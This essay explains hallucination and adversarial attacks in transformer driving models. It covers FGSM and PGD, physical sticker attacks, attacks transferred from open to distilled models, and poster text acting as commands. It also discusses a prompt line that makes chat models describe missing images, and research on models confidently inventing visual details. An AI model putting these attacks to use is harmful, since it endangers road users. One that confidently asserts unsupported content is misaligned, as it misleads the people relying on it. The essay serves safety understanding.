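# Hallucination and adversarial vulnerability in transformer models, and why both matter in a driving model

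## What the two failures are and how transformers came to drive cars

Hallucination and adversarial vulnerability are two ways a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can produce false output. A model hallucinates when it gives a plausible output that its input or the facts do not support and presents it as true. A model is adversarially vulnerable when someone can find inputs that make it fail. Several carmakers and robotaxi companies now use transformers to help decide where a car goes, so both failures matter to people who have never used a chatbot.

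Engineers call it phantom braking when a car brakes for something that is not there, whatever the cause. For example, a driving model might mistake a signpost's shadow on a crossing for a pedestrian when the sun is low, and brake hard. It might also do so because someone has stuck a printed pattern on the signpost, designed to make the model report a person. In both cases the passengers feel the same jolt, and the driver behind has the same short distance in which to stop. Whether the model has the same fault in both cases is disputed, and the dispute is partly about how such a model works.

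### What a transformer computes

A transformer works on tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the model turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Its central operation is attention, through which the vector for one token takes in information from the others. From every token's vector the model computes three more: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, which yields a score for each pair, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The token's new vector is the average of all the values under those weights. In symbols:

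Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V are the stacked queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. In the sentence "the cyclist behind the bus braked", a model might give "cyclist" a large weight when it updates "braked". The model repeats this over many layers, applying a small conventional network after each round of attention.

A language model uses the result to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … y_T to an input x is therefore a product:

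p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Basic training raises the probability of whatever token came next in the training text. Whether the text was true does not enter the calculation.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues showed in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that transformers also work on images. Their vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14-by-14 grid of square patches and treats each of the 196 patches as a token. Attention can then relate any patch to any other from the first layer on. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision before, slide small filters over the image, so an early layer combines only neighboring pixels, and only layers deep in the network combine information from opposite edges.

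### Where transformers sit in a car

For a long time, engineers built automated driving as a chain of separate programs for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a path. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the development from these chains to current designs. The chains failed in unusual situations, and small perception errors grew as they passed from one program to the next. Researchers therefore trained single networks to map sensor readings directly to driving actions, often by copying human drivers. Transformers came into use during this shift. TransFuser used one to combine data from different sensors, and other models of that generation joined perception and planning in one network. But engineers could tell little about why such a network had made the car act as it did, and the networks were still unreliable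 in rare situations. Language models seemed like a remedy because they bring a good deal of general knowledge.

One way to use that knowledge is to add a vision-language model, a transformer that takes images and text and answers in text. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes its two-part system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). An encoder fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar readings for quick reactions, while a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini handles scenes that call for more knowledge. If a vehicle is on fire ahead and the lane beside it is clear, the car has room to drive past, but the vision-language model can signal it to take another route. A decoder then uses the output of both parts to generate the car's path. The full model is too big to run in a vehicle, so Waymo trains a smaller model to imitate it, a process called distillation.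 A diagram in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows text prompts among the system's inputs and written rationales among its outputs.

Waymo does not let the vision-language model steer by itself. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the company says such models are too slow for real-time control and have limited spatial awareness. It also runs a separate validation layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law.

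A vision-language-action model (VLA) goes a step further and outputs the driving path or the controls. Hu and colleagues write the general form as

a_t = H(F(x))

The input x contains the camera images, perhaps lidar points, the car's speed and steering angle, and an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". F is the vision-language model, typically a vision transformer joined to a language model. H converts F's output into an action a_t at time t. That action may be a list of points the car should reach, a profile of speed and curvature, or direct values for steering, throttle and brake. Some versions of H generate the path one token at a time, as a chatbot generates a sentence. Others compute the numbers directly, choose among candidate paths, or use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a path.

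An early example is EMMA, a research model that Waymo (2024) built on Gemini and that generated paths directly from sensor data. A current example is NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super, an open VLA with 34 billion parameters. A 32-billion-parameter model interprets video from up to seven cameras, and a 2-billion-parameter diffusion model produces the path. The model also writes a "Chain-of-Causation" trace, a short explanation of why the scene calls for that action. On 1,434 difficult recorded samples, the best of six predicted paths was on average 0.911 meters from the real one over 6.4 seconds. But the other cars in a recording cannot react to what the model does. When NVIDIA ran the model in simulation, where its actions affected what happened next, it found collisions and close encounters that the comparison with recordings had missed.

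Models of this size are mostly used to train smaller ones. NVIDIA offered the earlier Alpamayo 1, with 10 billion parameters, for developers to distill into models that can run in a car. Customers' cars use more compact systems, and the Chinese carmaker XPENG is among the companies that have put a VLA into them. XPENG's *AI Transforms the World* (2026) dates the launch of its VLA 2.0 to March 2026, and Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) reports the full rollout on September 22. The name is a little misleading because, as XPENG (2026) explained before the launch, VLA 2.0 no longer translates the scene into language and instead generates driving commands directly from images. In November XPENG (2026) announced an architecture in which VLA 2.0 is the fast layer and a slower vision-language system plans above it, which brings the design closer to Waymo's.

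Li Auto, a competitor, also has a VLA on the road. According to 凤凰网科技's *理想汽车宣布下半年马赫VLA能力持续进化，Q4对齐特斯拉FSD V14* (2026), the company puts the system's response time at 0.28 seconds. A car at 120 kilometers an hour covers about nine meters in that time. If the figure holds in traffic, Waymo's complaint about slowness applies more to large vision-language models than to some of the models derived from them.

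Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA have been more cautious. Response.jp's *NVIDIAの自動運転ソフト「DRIVE AV」をメルセデス『CLA』に搭載…CES 2026* (2026) describes a new CLA in which an end-to-end AI system runs alongside a conventional safety system. The car's driving system is Level 2, so the driver must supervise it. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the companies' city driving assistant is already available in China and North America and is due in Stuttgart and Munich at the end of 2026.

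Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet Waymo's safety bar at its scale. Waymo is not a neutral judge because it sells the rival design, but few companies have comparable experience operating without a driver in the car.

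These choices affect what a false report looks like. Waymo's vision-language model can produce a false sentence or a false signal, and the rest of the system may or may not act on it. Alpamayo can produce a false sentence, a bad path, or both, and nothing guarantees that the two match. XPENG's VLA 2.0 does not have to produce any text about the scene, so if it responds to a pedestrian who is not there, the only outward sign may be a braking command on an empty road.

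### Hallucination

The term "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where Étienne Esquirol gave it its modern medical sense of a perception without an external object in early nineteenth-century France. Computer vision researchers later used it in a positive sense. Eric Mjolsness used the term in a doctoral thesis in 1986, and in 1999 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published a method for "face hallucination", which adds plausible detail to a blurred face. In machine translation, researchers were using it for a failure of statistical systems by the 2000s, and in 2017 researchers at Google applied it to neural translations unrelated to the source text.

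In 2018 the word "hallucination" returned to machine perception, this time as a term for errors. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach and colleagues studied captions that mention things absent from the picture. The same year, the journalist Tom Simonite used the word for false detections that adversarial attacks cause in machine vision. The word had therefore been used for both failures in the braking-car example. Its present meaning settled only after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when newspapers needed a name for fluent but false statements.

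Many researchers dislike the term "hallucination". The computer scientist Mary Shaw objects that it treats software as a person and passes off plain errors as quirks. Emily Bender and Nanna Inie have proposed "undesirable output" instead. The medical analogy also fails for a driving model. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, notes that a medical hallucination is a sensory experience without an external stimulus. A camera always supplies a stimulus, so a model that mistakes a shadow for a person has misread something real, which a psychiatrist would call an illusion. But the word is now so established that replacing it would cause more confusion than it resolved.

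Theorists have also defined hallucination formally, but for most purposes it is enough to compare the output with the input. The output may contradict the input, as when the image shows a red traffic light and the model writes that it is green. Or the input may not support the output, as when fog hides the far side of a crossing and the model writes that the crossing is clear. The crossing may be clear, but nothing in the image shows that it is.

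The usual technical terms do not match this division exactly. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts or goes beyond the input, so both driving examples count. They call it extrinsic if the training data do not support it, as when a language model invents a fact about a real person. By their test, even a historically correct answer can be an intrinsic hallucination. If a text states that Google was founded in 2001 and the task is to follow the text, a model that answers 1998, the real year, is hallucinating. The same is true of a driving model that reports a road's usual speed limit when a temporary sign at roadworks shows a lower one.

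Object hallucination, in which a model describes an object that is not in the image, is the kind of hallucination that matters most for the phantom pedestrian. A model can also make the opposite mistake and miss a pedestrian who is there. In a detector this is an ordinary error of omission, but a vision-language model that outputs "the crossing is empty" has also made an assertion that contradicts its input.

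None of these definitions refers to the source of the input. Cossio accordingly lists adversarial attacks among the causes of hallucination, alongside poor training data and overconfidence, and also among the types of factual error. On that reading, the person with the printed pattern caused a hallucination. Most research on attacks starts with the attacker instead, which requires different terms.

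### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered or chosen so that the model fails on it. Szegedy and colleagues gave the phenomenon its name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They changed photographs so slightly that a person would see no difference, and networks that had classified the originals correctly got the altered copies wrong. Write f for the model, x for an image and y for the correct answer. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

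f(x + δ) ≠ y, while |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255 in each color channel, so with a budget of 4/255 the attacker can shift each value by up to four steps, which is hard to notice.

A claim that an attack "works" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, controls and wants. One attacker may want any wrong answer, while another wants the model to detect a pedestrian who isn't there. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's internals and can calculate which pixel changes damage the answer most. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and must either learn from the model's responses or prepare the attack on another model and hope it carries over. Attacks often do carry over. Szegedy and colleagues found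 that many of their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. Anyone can download an open model such as Alpamayo and use its internals to prepare a white-box attack. The smaller model that a carmaker distills from it may stay private, and only a test can show how far an attack on Alpamayo carries over to that model.

A physical attack changes the world in front of the camera. The attacker in the opening scene controls only one signpost. The sticker has to work from many distances and angles, in changing light, through a camera the attacker has never touched. But it can change the brightness of the image by more than four steps, and its size and position describe it better than a value of ε does. Success or failure with tiny pixel changes in the laboratory therefore doesn't directly predict whether a sticker will work on the street.

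### What the architecture adds

Neither failure began with transformers. Translation systems hallucinated in the 2000s, and Szegedy and colleagues published their work on adversarial examples four years before the transformer existed. A carmaker that went back to older networks would still have both problems. The transformer architecture does change how a failure can spread and who can start one.

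Attention combines information from across the whole image, which helps when the meaning of a brake light depends on a truck two lanes away. But a sticker near the edge of the image can also affect what the model computes about the road in the middle, starting from the first layer. Convolutional networks differ in degree, since their deep layers also cover most of the image.

Early studies in 2021 and 2022 reached different answers on whether this makes vision transformers easier to attack, and they tested image classifiers far smaller than current driving models. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao et al., 2021) found vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai et al., 2021) argued that the comparison had been unfair. Once convolutional networks used the transformers' training recipes, the transformers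 lost their advantage against attacks, though they still coped better with unfamiliar kinds of images. *Patch-Fool* (Fu et al., 2022) concentrated the attack on individual patches instead of spreading it across the image, and under that threat model transformers could be the weaker ones. These results suggest that training and the threat model matter more than architecture.

Hajji and colleagues point out that each token a language model emits becomes fixed context for the tokens after it, so an early error can compound. Once a driving model has written "a pedestrian is stepping off the curb", the words "so the car must stop" become very likely, whatever the next camera frame would have shown. A model that writes its path as tokens has the same problem, because each point depends on the points before it. An attacker may therefore need to cause only one wrong word early in the output.

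Finally, a model with a language component can treat text in the scene as an instruction. The operator's request and the camera image both reach the model as vectors in one sequence, and the architecture does not firmly separate them. Words on a poster may therefore work as a command, without an attacker having to calculate any pixel changes. The model cannot ignore all text, because it has to obey stop signs. A system such as VLA 2.0, which skips the language step, may be less vulnerable to this attack, but it also has to respond to the text on signs.

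There are three main views of how the two failures relate. The first is that they are separate, because hallucination concerns how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use, while adversarial vulnerability concerns whether an attacker can make it go wrong. The second is that they are the same weakness, a reliance on patterns that usually hold, which either chance or an attacker can expose. The third is that the distinction does not matter in a driving model, because people on the road need protection from a dangerous maneuver whatever caused it.

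## The view that they are two separate failures

Engineers usually treat reliability and security as different jobs. A reliability engineer measures how often a system fails in normal use and tries to reduce that rate. A security engineer assumes an opponent who searches for any case in which the system fails, and who searches again after every repair. People who see hallucination and adversarial vulnerability as separate failures assign the first to reliability engineers and the second to security engineers. Carmakers already work under separate standards for safety and cybersecurity. The two failures also have different mathematical definitions, and theorists explain them differently.

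### Two quantities

Let D stand for the situations a car meets in ordinary use, each with an image x and a correct answer y. Let ℓ be the loss, a number for how bad an answer is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average-case error of a model f is its expected loss over D:

R_avg = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

If a model reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing in one of every 10,000 images and makes no other mistakes, R_avg is 0.0001. A hallucination rate is this kind of average.

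An attacker who can alter the image within the budget ε cares about the largest loss that any permitted change δ can cause. That is the worst-case error at x: 1 if some change makes the model fail, 0 if none does. Its average over D is the share of ordinary images that an attacker could turn into failures:

R_adv = E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that |δᵢ| ≤ ε

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) gives essentially this expression as the quantity that adversarial training minimizes. This kind of training uses attacked inputs so that the model learns to resist attacks.

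A model's error rates on ordinary and attacked inputs can be very far apart. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained a logistic regression, a model that only adds up weighted pixel values, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The model is so simple that the most damaging change to an image can be calculated exactly. It got 1.6% of the ordinary digits wrong and 99% of the attacked ones. The attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white, which is visible but leaves the digits readable to people.

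Average-case and worst-case error can also be equal. For example, a useless driving model might output "the crossing is clear" whatever the camera records. If 5% of crossings have someone on them, its average-case error is 5%. Its worst-case error is also 5%, because altering the images can't change the output. The model contradicts its input at every occupied crossing, even though it isn't vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

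Defenders of the first view tend to overlook one link between the quantities. An attacker may choose δ = 0 and leave the image unchanged, so R_adv can never be smaller than R_avg. A carmaker that could prove its model safe against every change within ε would therefore have limited its ordinary errors as well. But a low rate of ordinary error does not limit what an attacker can do, as the digits show.

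### Errors that need no attacker

The best-known theory of hallucination, from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), does not involve an attacker. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* begins with an example in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

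Their explanation compares generating a statement with judging, yes or no, whether a statement that somebody else supplies is valid. Generating is in a sense harder, since a model that generates only valid statements has implicitly sorted the valid candidates from the rest. A model that would judge badly must therefore also generate badly.

To make this exact, divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains only valid statements, which favors the model. Now set a judging test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half come at random from E. Any language model can sit this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise rejects it. Let err_judge be the share of wrong verdicts, and err the share of errors among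 the statements that the model generates. Then

err ≥ 2 · err_judge − |V|/|E| − c

The term c measures calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above it.

The bound comes from adding up probabilities. Suppose the model, as judge, accepts a tenth of all possible errors. It gives each of them a probability above 1/|E|, so it must generate those errors at least a tenth of the time. Or suppose it rejects a tenth of the training text. If it is well calibrated, about a tenth of its own output also falls below that threshold. Valid statements can account for only a little of this, at most |V|/|E| of all output, because there are |V| of them and each has a probability of no more than 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. Both kinds of misjudgment therefore lead to generated errors, and the bound includes a factor of 2 because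 each kind affects only half of the test.

For birthdays, the subtracted terms are small. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. Basic training also makes c small, because it tends to scale all the above-threshold probabilities up or down if that would lower the training loss.

How often judging fails depends on the kind of fact. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species that appear only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly a fifth. In the same way, if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training data, a base model, which has had only the basic training on text, should err on at least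 20% of birthdays. The facts that occur once are used only to estimate how many others never occur, so the model's errors need not be about the birthdays it saw once.

The 20% is rounded. The full theorem holds with 99% probability and subtracts c, a term of 2/364 for the number of wrong dates, and a term for sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows. With perfect calibration, the floor is about 19% for a billion training examples and about 8% for a million. The paper also shows that an efficient, calibrated algorithm can get close to the one-off share, so the bound can't be raised much for large training sets.

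The argument does not involve an opponent or a small change to an input, and it does not depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. This is a strong point for the first view, because the argument is enough to explain hallucination without referring to attacks.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to a driving model. A model could not have memorized whether a pedestrian is standing in this morning's fog, so the birthday result does not apply. The link between generating and judging still holds, in a weaker form. A yes-or-no question has one right answer and one wrong one, so |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound above is trivial. For such questions, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family can reach. So if no model of that family can tell a person from a post in thick fog more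 than 90% of the time, at least 10% of the forced yes-or-no reports in such fog will be wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and the same two colleagues returned to the subject in *Nature* in April 2026. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contrasts one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. On roads, lane markings and stop signs recur as grammar does, while a sofa in the fast lane is closer to a one-off detail such as a person's birthday.

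The theory also assumes that what counts as true is already settled. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, from which this work grew, a fact is whatever the source of the training documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it is true. A driving model has to be judged against the road in front of the car, which no collection of documents contains.

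### Why tests reward a guess

A finished product can avoid the errors that a base model of this kind has to make. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by having it look up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise output "I don't know". Companies train their models further after the basic stage, partly to reduce hallucination. OpenAI reported in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less but had not stopped. Kalai and colleagues blame the persistence of hallucination on the way developers score their models.

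Most tests award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even one in 365. Of ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. A developer who tunes a model to rank higher on such benchmarks is training it to guess when it is unsure.

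Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score of an answer becomes

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3, and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a guess that has a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and one with an 80% chance gains 0.2. Some school examinations have long worked this way.

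A car might say "I don't know" by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. Both have drawbacks, so a suitable confidence threshold t for a driving model would depend on the car's speed and the traffic behind it. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for errors would reflect the real harm they cause, but consider this impractical for general-purpose tests. Such a penalty may be more practical in driving, where a company knows what its model is for.

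A confidence threshold helps much less against an attacker, which is one of the better arguments for treating the two failures as separate. The threshold works only if a model's confidence is low when the model is wrong. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network, a small neural network of the time, that read handwritten digits. It misread 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A 90% threshold would have let most of those wrong answers through.

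The contrast is not complete, though, because models also make confident errors without an attacker. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for factual questions that a model reliably answers correctly when asked directly but gets wrong, with high certainty, in another setting. They found such errors in all three open models they tested, at rates between 9% and 43%. Existing methods for reducing hallucination did disproportionately badly on these errors. An honesty rule based on confidence would therefore miss some ordinary hallucinations too.

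### How an attacker searches

During training, software computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, which shows how to change each weight to lower the loss. An attacker uses the same calculation on the pixels of an image to find changes that raise the loss, and leaves the weights as they are.

The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

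δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

The symbol ∇ₓ ℓ is a list of numbers, one per pixel value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The sign function keeps only the direction of each number, so the attack brightens or darkens each pixel by the full ε, whichever raises the loss. One backward pass through the network computes all the directions. An attacker who wants a particular error, such as a false report of a pedestrian, lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

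A single step is crude. According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), FGSM produced error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness steps. A sixteenfold increase in the budget made little difference, probably because the slope at the starting point is a poor guide to what happens further away. Researchers soon repeated the step. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes FGSM as a one-step method and dates its iterative extension to 2016. The version that became standard is projected gradient descent (PGD):

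xₖ₊₁ = P( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(xₖ), y)) )

Here α is a step smaller than ε. If a pixel value ends up more than ε from the original, P moves it back to that limit. When ε is four brightness levels, the attack might change each value by one level, recompute the gradient, and repeat this dozens of times. PGD often starts from a random point within the limit, and trying several starting points improves its chance of success. If it fails, a better search might still succeed, so a model's true worst-case error may be higher than any attack has shown.

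A simple calculation shows why search finds failures that chance doesn't. Take a color image of 224 by 224 pixels. With three color channels it has 150,528 values. Let a linear model compute a pedestrian score by multiplying each value by a weight and adding up the results, and let every weight have a size of 0.001, some positive and some negative. The budget is 4/255, or about 0.0157 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, all the contributions add up:

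150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

Now give each value a change of the same size with a random sign. The contributions mostly cancel. Their average is zero, and a typical total grows only with the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 0.006

The two changes look equally faint to a person, but the aligned one moves the score almost 400 times as far. If reporting a pedestrian takes a rise of 1 in the score, the aligned change is more than enough. Random noise would move the score by as much as 0.03 only about once in two million tries, and it would practically never reach 1. More pixels widen the gap, because the attacker's total grows in proportion to the number of values, while the noise total grows only with the square root of that number.

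Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in training. Training the digit-reading network on images with random noise did almost nothing to protect it. Its error rate on attacked digits was 89.4% without the noise training and 86.2% or 90.4% with it, depending on the kind of noise. When they instead trained a larger version of the network on attacked digits, the rate fell to 17.9%. This difference is hard to explain if an attack is just a very unlucky piece of noise.

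The linear example illustrates how many tiny changes add up, but it describes deep networks poorly. Its inventors believed that real networks are vulnerable because they behave in a nearly linear way, an explanation that has held up poorly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how networks behave along straight lines through the space of images. It found significantly more bending in the FGSM direction than in random ones, whereas the linear account assumes that an image and its attacked copy lie in the same straight section. The case for two separate failures doesn't depend on that account. It requires only that a search finds damaging changes that are almost never found at random.

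A more serious objection is that fog, low sun and wet asphalt aren't random noise either. They change thousands of pixels together, often by far more than four brightness steps. The calculation shows that camera noise won't produce the attacker's pattern by chance, but it doesn't rule out weather triggering the same weakness in a different way. The second view starts from that possibility.

### Descriptions of images that were never there

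Models can hallucinate visual details without being given an image, which suggests that hallucination is not only the accidental form of a weakness to altered images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without any picture to 2025 versions of GPT-5, Gemini and Claude. All of these models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas plate reading BYR 3342 and exactly 98 people in a missing photograph of a crowd. When asked which tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

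The authors call this a mirage. They counted an answer as a mirage if GPT-5 judged that it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty. When they added an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence in the data, the mirage rate rose in all models but one, and most models then produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time.

This is close to an ideal case for the first view. In the definition of R_adv, the attacker adds δ to an image x, but here there is no image to perturb. The false report comes entirely from the question and from what the model learned in training.

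The likely cause also resembles the one that Kalai and colleagues describe. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six standard benchmarks of visual understanding and found that, without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. They then fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions held back from training, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions evidently contains many clues to the answers. If training rewards the right answer and the text is often enough to find it, a model can learn to ignore the image. Asadi and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since they did not examine what happens inside the models.

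When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, it was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried than when the prompt didn't mention the missing image. This result does not fit a simple explanation based on guessing. The researchers take it as a sign that the model has two modes, a cautious one and one in which it proceeds as though it had an image.

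Two things weaken the study as evidence for a clean separation. First, Asadi and colleagues do not regard a mirage as a hallucination. In their terms, a model hallucinates when it fills in false details within a sound setting, such as an invented reference in an essay. It produces a mirage when it invents the setting itself, even if its final answer is correct. This difference seems to be mostly a matter of labels. A hallucination is usually defined as a plausible output that the input does not support, and a confident description of an absent crowd fits that definition.

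The question is also an input. The team found that adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" raised the mirage rate dramatically. It also seemed to disable whatever safeguards the companies had built into their chat interfaces, where mirages were otherwise less common. An attacker could add that line deliberately to make a model more likely to describe a missing image. So the study rules out an attack on the pixels, but it does not show that attackers can't influence these errors.

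The follow-up work leaves open how today's strongest models would do on the same questions. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studies a case that matters more for cars, where the model has an image but may not be using it. The method compares the answer a model gives with the image to the answer it gives without it. If the two are nearly the same, the image probably contributed little. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that the earlier project covered two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B, and dropped a third model because too few of its answers were free of mirages.

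*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* trains ten base models to refuse when the image is blank or unrelated. The remaining mirages are concentrated where valid and wrong images are hard to tell apart. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which implies that errors in generating should persist where judging is hard. Carmakers should worry about these ambiguous images too. Ordinary software can detect that a camera has stopped sending frames, but it is much harder to recognize a frame that arrives on time and, because of spray on the lens or a low sun, shows too little for anyone to tell whether the crossing is clear.

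In an interview with Tangermann, in *Frontier AI Models Are Doing Something Absolutely Bizarre*, Mohammad Asadi asked how far anyone should trust a model that reports signs of melanoma in a picture if it can report the same signs without one. The same question applies when a driving model reports that the crossing is clear.

Attacks can also succeed without any hallucination. A jailbreak is an input designed to get past a model's safety restrictions. If it works, the model may give forbidden instructions that are accurate. In a car, a poster that reads "turn left here" might make a vision-language model turn left even as it describes the poster, the road and the traffic correctly. Together with the mirages, these cases show that each failure can occur without the other, which supports the view that they are distinct.

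### Whose intent?

Many researchers instead distinguish the two failures by intent. For example, *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on language and vision-language models, describes hallucinations as spontaneous errors that occur when a model encounters unfamiliar subjects or incomplete context, with no malice in the input or the output. In its account, jailbreaks come from inputs that an attacker crafts to produce harmful output. According to the survey, attacks can induce hallucinations, but the two failures are still fundamentally different.

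Distinguishing hallucinations from successful attacks helps in evaluating jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues explain that jailbreak tests often count too many successes. When a model complies with a request for dangerous instructions, the evaluator records a breach, even if the instructions are invented and would not work. BABYBLUE, a tool by Mei and colleagues, relies on the distinction. It checks whether an output is coherent, correct and usable before counting it as a real breach.

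But the survey does not apply this distinction consistently. An earlier section calls jailbreaking "a structural hallucination" and traces it to incomplete training data, ambiguous language and uncertain generation. For this it cites a paper by Banerjee and colleagues whose title includes the claim that language models will always hallucinate. The survey therefore applies an argument about spontaneous error to attacks, with little change to the reasoning. That would be hard to do if the two failures had nothing in common inside the model.

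Research on hallucination by Simhi and colleagues also shows how hard it is to separate the two failures. They studied hallucination "under benign conditions" and avoided adversarial prompts. But to find errors on facts that a model can answer, they designed alternative prompts with the same meaning and kept the cases in which the model then failed. Inputs chosen because a model fails on them come very close to the definition of an adversarial example. These errors are classed as hallucinations because the researchers who chose the inputs asked plain questions and meant no harm.

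But intent is a fact about a person, and the model has no access to it. Sunlight through a tree might throw a pattern on the signpost at the crossing. On another day, someone might stick a printed pattern on the post that produces exactly the same camera image, pixel for pixel. If the rest of the input is also the same, the model runs the same calculation and reports the same pedestrian both times. On the intent-based account, the first report is a hallucination and the second is the result of an attack. An investigator could not tell the two apart by examining the model, because its calculation was the same both times, and would have to look at the post instead.

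Some cases fall in between. An advertiser puts a carefully chosen, life-size photograph of a runner on a bus shelter to sell shoes, and a car brakes for it. A teenager wears a T-shirt with a stop sign on it, perhaps because it is funny and perhaps to see what robotaxis do. Classifying the T-shirt case by intent would require knowing what the teenager was thinking.

A defender of the first view has a good reply, which is to distinguish the two failures by R_avg and R_adv rather than by intent. Both quantities are properties of a model, given a set of ordinary situations and a budget, and neither depends on what anyone intends. The attacker in R_adv is only a way to describe a maximum. On this version, there may be no answer to whether a single false report is a hallucination or an adversarial failure, but that doesn't matter much, because one can still ask how often a model fails and whether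 someone looking for failures could find them.

This version is right that an attacker can make a rare error matter much more. Suppose the pattern of light on the signpost occurs at one crossing in ten million. It adds 0.0000001 to the average-case error, and a fleet that passes ten million crossings a day will brake for it about once a day, at an unpredictable place. Someone who prints the pattern and puts it up beside a busy road can make every car in the fleet that passes it brake. The model's weakness is the same in both cases, but the attacker has chosen the place and raised the error's probability there from one in ten million to nearly one. A reliability engineer could reasonably have left so rare an error for later, but a security engineer could not.

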